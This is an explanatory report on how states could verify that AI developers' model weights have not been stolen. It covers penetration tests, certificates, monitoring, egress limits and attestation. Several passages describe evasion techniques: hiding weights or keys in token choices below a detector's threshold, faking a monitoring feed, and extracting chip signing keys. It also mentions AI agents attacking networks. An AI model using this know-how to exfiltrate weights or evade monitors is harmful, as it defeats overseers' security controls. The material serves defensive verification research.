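The IAEA's method would also focus inspectors on the wrong country if a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights. IAEA analysts draw conclusions about a state mainly from evidence about that state's own sites, purchases and research. After such a theft, the best remaining evidence might be a small group of machines in the thief's country. Inspectors could study the developer's country for years without finding those machines, and they would have no right to look in the thief's country if it had not joined the agreement.

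## What does a penetration test run by the verifier show?

A verifying state could try to break in instead of studying the host's records. In a penetration test, a team of hackers attacks an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses and see whether the defenders notice. Conventional tests often examine a single system, but the relevant kind for a verifying state is a "red team" test, which imitates an attack on a whole organisation, including its staff.

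### How a test is arranged

European financial regulators have published the most detailed rules for such tests, in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). A public authority notifies a bank, which appoints a small control team. Nobody else at the bank, including the security staff, knows about the test. The control team chooses which critical functions to test, usually no more than ten, and sets a "flag" for each system that supports them, such as a file the testers have to reach. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and how.

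The testers then have at least 12 weeks to attack the bank's live systems. They report every week to the control team, which can stop the test at any time. Afterwards, the testers and the defenders go through the attack together, step by step. At an AI developer, the flag could be a dummy file stored beside the weights, so the testers could prove they had reached that location without touching a real model.

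Secrecy matters because security staff who expect a test will be more alert than usual, which changes the result, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains. But secrecy is hard to guarantee, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020) asks signatories to confirm only "to the best of our knowledge" that the defenders had no warning. Under a treaty, the officials who authorised the test could tip off the developer. One remedy would be to let the testers attack on any date within a year. Defenders who had been tipped off would then have to stay alert all year, which would make the weights more secure.

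### What success and failure show

A test measures whether the testers get in and whether the defenders notice.

| Result | Defenders noticed | Defenders did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Testers reached the weights | There is a way in, but a thief using it might be caught | There is a way in, and an earlier thief may have used it unseen |
| Testers failed | The defences worked against this attack | The defenders might also miss a better attack |

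A successful test proves that the developer had a weakness that day, while a failed one shows only that this team did not get in with the methods and time it had. Repeated failures do put a limit on the chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce n failures at least 5 percent of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

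| Failed attempts | Highest chance of success per attempt, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty failed attempts to break in are compatible with a 14 percent chance of success per attempt. An attacker with that chance who made ten independent attempts would get in about 78 percent of the time. EU law requires the largest banks and certain other financial firms to undergo a full penetration test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. At that rate, 20 tests would take about 60 years.

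### Why real attackers can do better

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but one team's attempts are not, because a team that lacks the skill to find a particular flaw will probably miss it every time. Suppose four teams make five attempts each, and each team's attempts always succeed or fail together. The 20 failures then count as only four, and the limit rises from 14 to 53 percent. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a review of the British scheme for testing banks, similarly urges banks to change testers between tests to get a wider range of methods.

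A state attacker also has options that testers lack. It can spend years on one target, and it may know of flaws that nobody has reported to the software's maker. It can also bribe or threaten employees, whereas banks following the ECB's rules forbid their testers to do either.

The ECB partly makes up for this with "leg-ups". If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them something a real attacker might have obtained with more time, such as access to the internal network. This could be especially useful at an AI developer, where testers given an ordinary employee's login could find out, without recruiting anyone, how much a recruited employee could reach. But the test report would have to list every leg-up, because a team that reached the weights with help has not shown that an outsider could do so without it.

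### Five months inside a federal agency

The best-documented test of a government body began in early 2023, when CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attacked a large civilian agency it does not name. American law lets CISA look for weaknesses in a federal agency's systems without warning the agency or asking its permission.

The team got into one part of the network through a known flaw that the agency had not fixed, and into another by deceiving an employee with an email. It took control of the main network, reached some of the agency's most sensitive systems and moved into another federal organisation. After meeting its first objectives, it tried to attract attention by using a wider range of methods, many of them cruder. It left the logs intact. After five months, the security centre still did not appear to be investigating, so the team told it about the test and spent the next three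 months helping it improve.

A fault in the team's software once sent out 8 gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. At that rate, a thief could send out two terabytes of weights in 250 afternoons.

The agency's security software had blocked several of the team's tools, including the first one, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into odd network activity without the security centre knowing. The testers watched the investigation and moved their tools elsewhere. Whether the agency "detected" the intrusion therefore depends on whether an alert is enough, or whether somebody also has to understand the alert and remove the intruder. A treaty would have to settle this beforehand.

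This was one agency with serious weaknesses, such as passwords that had not changed in eight years, and a leading AI developer may be much better defended. But a second published exercise had a similar outcome. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) describes a test requested by a critical infrastructure operator, in which the team reached a control panel for the operator's industrial equipment.

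### What the bank tests have found

Banks have been through many more tests, but regulators publish only general findings. The Bank of England reviewed 13 tests from 2025 and counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test, each of them a single step that worked rather than a complete break-in. The weaknesses included poorly adjusted alarms and trouble noticing data on its way out, which a developer would need to notice during a theft of weights.

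The review does not give the share of attacks that the banks' defenders noticed. Somebody could probably calculate it for the European tests, because the guidance in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) requires defenders to list what they detected at each step of the attack. A treaty could require developers to give the verifying state the same figure without the details behind it.

European regulators also do not grade the results or set a pass mark. According to the Bundesbank's *TIBER-DE*, a test is successful if it was carried out correctly. The certificate confirms that the bank followed the test's rules. A bank whose testers reached every target can receive the same certificate as one that kept them out, so a verifying state that saw only the certificate would learn almost nothing about security.

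No leading AI developer appears to have published a comparable account of a test on its own network. Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open, but it was not running an organised test of whether DeepSeek's defenders would notice an intruder.

### Is someone already inside?

A penetration test cannot show whether a developer has already been breached, because testers look for a way in, not for people who have already used one. The hackers behind the SolarWinds attack left a way into the network of Denmark's central bank that stayed open for seven months until FireEye found it, according to documents reported by Insurance Journal (2021). Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* describes the programme of red-team tests that the central bank had been running for the Danish financial sector since January 2019. This does not establish that anyone was testing the bank's own network during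 those seven months, but it does show that an institution can know a great deal about simulated attacks and still be unaware of a real one.

Testers may come across a real intruder by chance. The ECB's rules allow a bank to suspend a test if this happens. During the last three months of CISA's exercise, the team helped the agency separate the test's traces from other unexplained activity, which could have come from a real attacker.

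A successful test also gives inspectors a lead for finding earlier breaches. If the testers used a flaw that had been open for three months, inspectors can search the logs from those months for anyone else who used it. CISA reports that an unknown third party exploited the same flaw as its own team, but does not say where. A failed test provides no such lead, and a thief may still have got in last year through a flaw that the developer has since repaired.

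### Planting an intrusion to measure detection

Inspectors can learn more about undetected breaches by simulating some. Without telling the defenders, the host would let testers start inside the network and try to send a dummy file the same size as the weights to an outside machine. Because the testers would not have to break in first, they could repeat this many times and record how often the defenders noticed and how long detection took.

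Suppose the defenders noticed 8 out of 20 planted thefts. The estimated detection probability would be 40 percent, as assumed in the earlier example, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent. By Bayes' rule, if the probability of a compromise was 30 percent beforehand, finding nothing would lower it to between 13 and 26 percent. That range is wide, but it is at least based on a measurement. If the defenders noticed all 20, the rule of three would apply to the thefts they missed, and they could still be missing up to 14 percent of such thefts.

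The estimate holds only for thefts that resemble the planted ones. CISA tested an agency whose defenders were used to catching the agency's own red teams, which worked in particular ways. An unfamiliar team got past nearly all of their detection. Repeated thefts by one team would likewise train the defenders to catch that team, so the measured detection rate would rise faster than the developer's security improved. To limit this effect, different teams would have to take turns, with long and irregular gaps between thefts. Even then, the rate would not apply to copying that the host itself had ordered.

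### Who would the host let in?

A test that succeeds gives the testers a working way to steal the weights. If they work for a rival government, the host has to trust them not to use it later or pass it to their intelligence service, and few hosts would agree to that. If a treaty allowed such tests, spies caught in the network could also claim to be running one. To prevent this, the testers could leave a sealed plan with a neutral body before each test, which would open it if the defenders caught someone.

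A neutral team would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. But people able to imitate the most capable states would probably have trained in one of those states' intelligence services, and both sides would have to believe that the team's members no longer had ties to it.

Another option is to seal the report. European authorities already do something similar when a bank operates in several countries. A foreign authority that takes part as an observer receives the scope of the test, a summary, the repair plan and the certificate. The lead authority can ask for versions of the summary and plan that omit machine names and network addresses. But these authorities cooperate under shared EU law, and the summary still describes the vulnerabilities. A rival government would have to accept less, perhaps only a list of which flags the testers reached, what leg-ups they had, and which steps the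 defenders noticed and when. The list wouldn't reveal how to get in, but the government would have to trust whoever compiled it.

The host might prefer to use its own team and let foreign observers watch. Observers would struggle to judge how hard the team was trying, so a dishonest host could easily have the team fail on purpose. A successful break-in would be more believable, because the host has little reason to invent a weakness. Even when nobody suspects a bank of cheating, the ECB bars the most significant banks from using in-house testers and lets others use them only in exceptional circumstances. Observers could make a deliberate failure harder to stage by choosing the date, the flags and the starting point.

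Planted thefts suit this arrangement best. The host supplies the access, so the observers do not learn a way in, and they can time the alarm themselves. They would still learn something about what the defenders miss, which is a reason to give the verifying state only the totals.

### Automated testers

AI systems are making attacks easier to simulate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, the result is evidence that the model can break in, but it doesn't show whether the model could remain undetected.

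With automated testers, 300 attempts on one developer could become affordable. If all of them failed, the rule of three would put the chance of success per attempt at no more than about 1 percent, but only if the attempts were independent. Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so 300 failures by one model may provide only as much evidence as a few independent failures. Testing with models from several developers would give better evidence. The strongest tester available may be the model whose weights the host is protecting, in which case only the host could run it. The host would also want firm limits on any automated tester, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

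Better AI models also make earlier failed attacks less informative. Twenty failed attacks in January are evidence of what testers could do at the time, but a model released in June may find a flaw in the same software that all of them missed. Attack methods also spread quickly. About two weeks after CISA's team got into the federal agency, someone added code for exploiting the same flaw to a popular free hacking toolkit. Far less skilled people could then carry out an attack that had required specialists, and the agency had only just fixed the flaw, if it had fixed it at all.

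## How long does a security certificate stay true?

A security certificate, like a penetration test, describes security at a particular time. Companies that handle other people's data already buy such certificates, and a host state would probably offer them as evidence about its AI developers.

| Scheme | Time covered | What the auditor or assessor attests |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | One day | The company describes its security measures fairly, and their design suits their purpose |
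| SOC 2 Type II | A period, often six to 12 months | The same, and the measures worked throughout the period |
| ISO 27001 | Three years, with a shorter audit each year | The company's way of managing security risks meets an international standard |
| FedRAMP | Monthly reports and a yearly assessment | How well the measures met the US government's requirements when tested |

SOC 2 comes from the American accountants' professional body. For a Type II report, the auditor tests samples, for example by picking 25 of the year's new employees and checking that a manager approved each one's access. The auditor's opinion offers only "reasonable assurance", and the company chooses which systems the audit covers. In the months between reports, companies often give customers an unaudited letter stating that nothing important has changed.

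An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying risks, choosing security measures and reviewing them. A company can follow that process carefully and still choose measures too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service, so a verifying state could not rely on the certificate alone.

Auditors under these schemes do not attest that nobody has broken in. A SOC 2 report must describe significant incidents the company knows about, but the auditor does not search the network for unknown intruders. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may carry them out.

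FedRAMP, which covers cloud services that American federal agencies use, comes closest to continuous assurance. Cloud companies traditionally scan their systems and report unrepaired flaws every month. Under FedRAMP 20x, a reform announced in March 2025, they replace much of the paperwork with evidence that software can collect and check automatically, such as whether every administrator account currently requires a second login step. This evidence is more current, but it still describes the state of the security measures, and the login check would still pass if an intruder had stolen an administrator's open session.

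### Certified and breached

Okta, which manages logins for thousands of companies, held an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II reports when a hacker got into its customer support system on 28 September 2023. Two customers, 1Password and BeyondTrust, reported suspicious activity within days. Okta's investigators searched for two weeks without finding any suspicious downloads. They were checking the records of individual support cases, but the hacker had opened the files through a different menu, which the system logged as a different kind of event. Okta's investigators found the downloads after BeyondTrust sent them an IP address that the hacker had used.

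Okta first estimated that the hacker had taken files belonging to 134 customers. In late November it disclosed that the hacker had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used its main support system.

The breach did not make Okta's certificates false, because no auditor had certified that the company was free of intruders. Monthly reporting does not prevent such breaches. When hackers used the stolen signing key to enter Microsoft's email service in 2023, the service had a FedRAMP authorisation, which requires monthly reports.

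### How quickly a certificate ages

Suppose inspectors could do what these auditors do not, and certify correctly that a developer has no compromise today. The certificate would still become less reliable every day. If new compromises arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one within t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.2, meaning one compromise every five years on average, a certificate that was true when issued has an 18 percent chance of being false a year later. After three years, the lifetime of an ISO 27001 certificate, the chance is 45 percent.

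Real inspectors could not be certain even on the first day. In the earlier example, one clean check lowered the probability of a compromise from 30 percent to about 20 percent. At the same rate of 0.2 a year, new compromises would raise the probability back to 30 percent in less than eight months and to 35 percent after a year. The check would still have been worth making, because without it the probability after a year would have been 43 percent.

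Nobody knows the true rate for AI developers, and it is unlikely to be constant. It would probably rise when a developer finishes a model that other states badly want, or when new attack tools become available. A treaty that fixed inspections at one a year would not allow for these changes.

### What live evidence changes

Live monitoring shortens the time when nobody is checking for compromises. Suppose a monitoring system immediately detects 40 percent of new compromises, cannot detect the other 60 percent and never raises a false alarm. If it has raised no alarm, the developer could still have a compromise of the kind it cannot detect. With 0.2 new compromises a year, those arrive at a rate of 0.12 a year (0.2 × 0.6).

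| Time since a true certificate | Chance of a compromise, with no monitoring | Chance with live monitoring and no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7% | 1% |
| 3 months | 5% | 3% |
| 1 year | 18% | 11% |
| 3 years | 45% | 30% |
| 5 years | 63% | 45% |

A yearly audit that could recognise the same 40 percent of compromises would also lower the figure to 11 percent at the end of the first year, as long as traces of those compromises had survived. The day before the audit, the figure would be 18 percent. Live monitoring gives the verifying state the benefit of that audit every day, but the detection probability stays at 40 percent. Okta had records of the downloads throughout its two-week search, but the investigators were looking at the wrong kind of record, so receiving the records faster would not have helped.

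Speed does have two practical advantages. Monitors can read logs before the developer deletes them, so they may detect a theft that would have left no trace by the time of a yearly audit. They may also catch a theft before it is complete. A thief who copies two terabytes of weights at 16 gigabytes a day has less than 6 percent of the file after a week, which is not enough to run the model.

### Seals, cameras and Iran's missing years

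Nuclear inspectors have long had to keep a finding valid between visits. Measuring a container of uranium takes time, so IAEA inspectors measure it once and seal it. If the seal is intact on their next visit, they can rely on the old measurement. Some seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time whenever someone opens the loop. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings record activity in places that inspectors cannot seal, such as spent fuel ponds.

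The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". A finding from last year still holds because an unbroken record shows that nobody has moved or opened anything since. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, the inspectors have to measure again.

Iran broke this record in stages. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras at sites such as its workshops for enrichment centrifuges. The cameras kept running, and Iran promised to hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions, but it never handed them over. In June 2022 it had 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment removed.

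The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made, and about its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore that knowledge. Returning inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but they could not tell from the count whether Iran had made others while nobody was watching and stored them elsewhere.

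Enriched uranium is different because inspectors can measure it again. They kept checking Iran's stock until Israel attacked in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. If Iran presented all of that uranium, inspectors could weigh it and resolve most of the uncertainty that has built up since the checks stopped.

A gap in the monitoring of an AI model resembles the missing centrifuge records, since inspectors cannot count copies hidden elsewhere. A developer that was unmonitored before an agreement therefore starts with a gap that nobody can fill later. If a model was finished 18 months before monitoring began, and compromises occur at a rate of 0.2 a year, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one occurred during the gap. Even flawless monitoring afterwards would not lower that chance.

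States could reduce the problem by making the strictest promises only about models trained after monitoring starts. A new model's weights would be monitored from the time they were created, and older models would matter less as better ones replaced them. But an intruder already in the network, or an employee a spy had already recruited, would still be there when the new training run began.

### Who was watching by late 2026

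On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. The scope of these findings seems wide enough to include a theft of model weights, but METR specializes in how AI models behave, and detecting a foreign intelligence service in a network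 takes different skills.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four will evaluate its models' alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's two assessments focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. None of these assignments involves looking for stolen weights.

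Assessors working inside a company also watch it for only a limited time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for security reasons and will select the staff Apollo's team can speak to. OpenAI would have an obvious reason to withhold details of how it guards its weights.

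The developers choose these evaluators, and Anthropic directly pays one of them, Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business. The Standard reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers and take no payment that depends on their findings. Even evaluators who met those conditions would answer to the public or the developer, and a foreign government would learn only what they published.

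The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for an outside auditor. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The auditor is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

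Those controls monitor what the models can do in areas such as cyber attacks and biological threats, and keep them from hacking other systems, so a company could honour the accord without anyone auditing its defences against thieves. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires publication. The accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and Desai points out that it does not define independence. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour.

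Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires outside audits of large AI developers. Such an audit addresses theft only to the extent that it covers how the developer protects its weights. Laws elsewhere already give auditors something to test. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. But an American state's audit law is meant to inform its own officials and residents, and a foreign government would probably see no more than the public does.

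The European Union has come closest to questioning foreign developers about theft. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. In late August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information under the act. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity among the subjects, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports questions about guarding models against physical, human and AI-related risks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of the riskiest models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which contains the security requirement.

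The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in an interview, reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The fine for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because American and Chinese developers want to sell in Europe, an outside authority can question them about their security. However, it receives the developers' own account. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, but that would not reveal whether somebody had copied it.

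| Arrangement | Does it cover theft of weights? | What can a foreign state see? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Possibly, under incidents and practices | METR's published findings, after redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No, they study models, safeguards and monitoring | Published reports |
| White House accord's auditor | Not expressly | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Illinois's audit law | Only if the audit includes weight security | Probably only what is public |
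| EU requests for information | Yes, through the developer's own answers | The Commission sees the answers, but other governments have no right to them |

### A new target and a false feed

A host state could object that permanent access for outsiders gives spies another way in. Anthropic already keeps its models' architecture from METR's team because it fears leaks through evaluators who may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's assessors may get access to source code and model checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. An intelligence service that recruited an assessor would gain much of what it could get from an employee. A live feed of security logs would also be dangerous, because a rival government could use it to learn which accounts matter and when the staff go home.

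The verifying state objects too, because the host supplies the feed. A dishonest host could replay a quiet day's records while somebody copied the weights.

Sending less information answers much of the first objection. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes methods that let a developer run a program on its private data and give outsiders only the result, with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Both sides can inspect the program beforehand, which they can't do with a human visitor's memory. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. A security monitor built this way could be limited to reporting the number of copies of the weights and whether any log had a gap. But the demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, and Harack doubts that current confidential computing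 would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

Harack suggests using cryptographic commitments to address the false feed. Each day, the host would give the verifying state a short digital fingerprint of its logs that reveals nothing about their contents. Inspectors could later examine the logs in a data centre that both sides oversee, and any change made since that day would produce a different fingerprint. A developer could start providing fingerprints before an agreement existed, so that inspectors who arrived in 2028 would know that nobody had rewritten the logs from 2027.

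The fingerprint does not help if the host falsified the logs before making it. Planted thefts would catch a host that suppressed alarms indiscriminately. If five thefts were planted, a host that hid half of its alarms at random would have only a 3 percent chance of reporting all five (0.5⁵). But a host that has ordered its own staff to copy the weights knows which alarm to hide and can let the others through. Ruling that out would require records from monitoring hardware that the host cannot alter without leaving visible damage.

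## Which protections can be built so that outsiders can check them?

Engineers can design a site so that outsiders can check, for example, that no more than one gigabyte left through the monitored lines yesterday, although nobody can check that no one has ever stolen the weights. The weights of a large model take up so much space that a tight limit on egress, meaning data leaving a protected network or building, makes stealing them over the network very slow. The limit applies equally to a foreign hacker, a recruited engineer and the host government.

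### Limiting how much data can leave

Sending one terabyte of weights through a line limited to one gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

That figure assumes a single site. If 20 data centres hold the model, each with its own daily limit of one gigabyte, a thief with access to all of them could take a twentieth of the file from each and finish in 50 days. The thief could also cut the time by three quarters by compressing the weights from two bytes each to half a byte, which usually reduces a model's ability only a little. The inspectors also have to know about every line, because a forgotten fibre carrying 10 gigabits a second could take out a terabyte in less than 14 minutes.

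One gigabyte of outgoing data a day may be enough for a site that only trains or stores models, but a site that answers customers has to send out much more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a provider that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic could steal a terabyte in one day.

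A simple limit on traffic has to be even looser because of how the traffic is formatted. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a chatbot often sends each token separately, with formatting data around it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that this extra data takes up about 200 bytes per token. The choice of token carries at most about two bytes of information, so a limit on raw traffic would have to be roughly 100 times higher than the text requires.

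### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the server running a model can hide the model's weights in its answers. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the software then draws one at random. The thief's software could instead pick "big" to send a 0 or "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and decode them, while anyone else would see normal text.

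Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to detect this. A starting number, called the seed, determines all the random draws. If the developer records the seed, a separate trusted server can take a random sample of past answers, run the same model with the same seeds and compare the tokens. The server can process a whole answer at once, so checking an answer takes considerably less computing time than generating it did.

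Even an honest server will not match perfectly. AI chips add numbers in an order that varies with how busy they are, which changes the rounding and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The checker therefore accepts mismatches that it estimates rounding could explain. A thief can still hide a little data by choosing among the accepted tokens. If the checker would accept A different tokens at some position, the thief can send at most log₂A bits there, which is one bit for two tokens and nothing for one. Adding up the limits for each position gives a ceiling that holds for any method of hiding data.

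For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the thief could send less than 0.5 percent of what would otherwise have been possible.

| What leaves the site | Available to the thief per day | Time to remove 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One line limited to 1 gigabyte | 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days |
| The same limit at 20 sites | 20 gigabytes | 50 days |
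| 1,000 gigabytes of unchecked answers | 1,000 gigabytes | 1 day |
| 1,000 gigabytes of checked answers | Less than 5 gigabytes | More than 200 days |

The checker's rate of false alarms on an honest server is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 in 100 tokens in their abstract and as 1 in 10,000 in their list of results. Either rate would produce a great many false alarms at a company that sends out billions of tokens a day. The researchers leave each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an investigation.

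In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the checker classes as dangerous. Over runs of 250 answers, the rule raised an alarm on at least 98 percent of honest runs and missed a crude attack every time. An exact comparison would be no better, because 41 to 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch.

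Their own method accumulates evidence across answers in a score that starts at 1. Once suspicious mismatches have become more common than on an honest server, each answer multiplies the score by a number above or below 1. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 percent chance of setting it off, however long the monitoring lasts, provided its traffic stays similar to the traffic used to calibrate the method.

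This method caught the crude attack on all four models tested, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. It did much worse against a thief who knows the seed and hides data only where two tokens are nearly tied. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model for which Rinberg and colleagues calculated their ceiling, the method never caught this attack within 250 answers, even when the thief sent 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 500 days in the example above, counting each token as two bytes, so the attack stays within the ceiling.

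But Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker could copy an encrypted backup of the weights from somewhere less well guarded, and would then need to send out only the key instead of a terabyte. A typical key has 256 bits, which at 0.03 bits per token would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or around 30 answers of the length tested. Egress limits therefore protect the weights only if they also cover every encrypted copy, or if the keys never reach a machine that serves customers.

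### Taps on every cable

Rinberg and colleagues designed their check for a developer defending itself against an intruder. It relies on complete logs and an honest checking server, and under a treaty a dishonest host would control both. Cankaya and colleagues try to remove this dependence with a gateway on the cables that leave the data centre. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, builds a full inspection system around the idea. It would work like this:

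1. Inspectors confirm that every cable out of the site passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway rewrites the parts of each data packet that a sender can choose freely, and evens out the timing, because either could carry a hidden message. Host and verifier generate the replacement values together, each committing to a number before seeing the other's.
3. The gateway calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifying state. A splitter made of fused glass fibre gives the host a copy of everything that leaves on this line.
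4. The host stores the traffic itself.
5. The verifying state later picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to bring the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre, where each side's computers check them against the hashes and run the model again.
6. If the computers of both sides agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

The verifying state sends requests into the room through a one-way link. The simplest version has a laser outside the room and a light detector inside, with no laser inside to send anything back.

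Random checks make bulk theft very risky, even when the thief goes slowly. Suppose again that a site sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, and that the verifying state checks five random slices of each day's traffic. A thief removing a terabyte has to fill a full day's worth of slices with stolen data, whether in one day or spread over a year. About five checks should land on stolen data, and the chance that none do is less than 1 percent (e⁻⁵). The same odds apply if a host government orders its own staff to copy the weights, a case that logs, vetting and planted thefts could not cover.

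The calculation assumes that rerunning the model clearly exposes a stolen slice. But a thief who hides a fraction of a bit in each token can still use rounding errors as cover. Cankaya cites an earlier project, Verde, that made several Nvidia chips give identical results by fixing the order of the arithmetic. If developers adopted this, untampered answers would match the rerun exactly, and the thief would lose most of that cover. However, it would probably slow the chips down, and a Chinese inspectorate would presumably want Chinese chips in the sealed room rather than Nvidia's.

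Whoever makes the verifying hardware could hide functions in its chips that inspectors cannot find. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore contains no digital chip that both sides have to trust. Each side relies on its own computers, and both inspect the splitters and other optical parts, which have no computing power and are simple enough to examine under a microscope. If the verifying state used its equipment to smuggle out secrets, the host would see data that did not match its own calculation.

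Several weaknesses remain. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring of the site to others, although a hidden radio transmitter or an unrecorded cable would bypass the gateway. The sealed room needs a copy of the weights, so it is another place they could be stolen from. A malicious computer in the room can also send one bit by deliberately failing, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. A mismatch may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and Cankaya has not yet worked out how rival governments would agree on the cause. He also asks readers whether a developer could account for all its outgoing traffic, much of which is administrators' logins and file transfers rather than model output.

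Many of the parts already exist. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that manufacturers sell fibre splitters in volume and that stock exchanges use taps that can handle 800 gigabits a second. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an engineering firm's speed tests of different ways to hash traffic. The complete system is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

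### Attestation and the attacks of 2025

Attestation relies on the chip to provide evidence that outsiders can check. When a machine with confidential computing starts up, the chip takes a fingerprint of its firmware and software and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. The verifying state checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the fingerprint with that of a program both sides have approved, such as one that can run the model but has no function for exporting the weights. The chip also encrypts the data in its memory, so the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

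All of this depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a false report for an unprotected machine. In 2025 several academic teams defeated such protections by attaching a device to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University that October. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they obtained signing keys from an Intel server processor with current security updates. They also used the keys to undermine the confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips, which work alongside such processors. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these protections to withstand someone with physical access to the memory connection.

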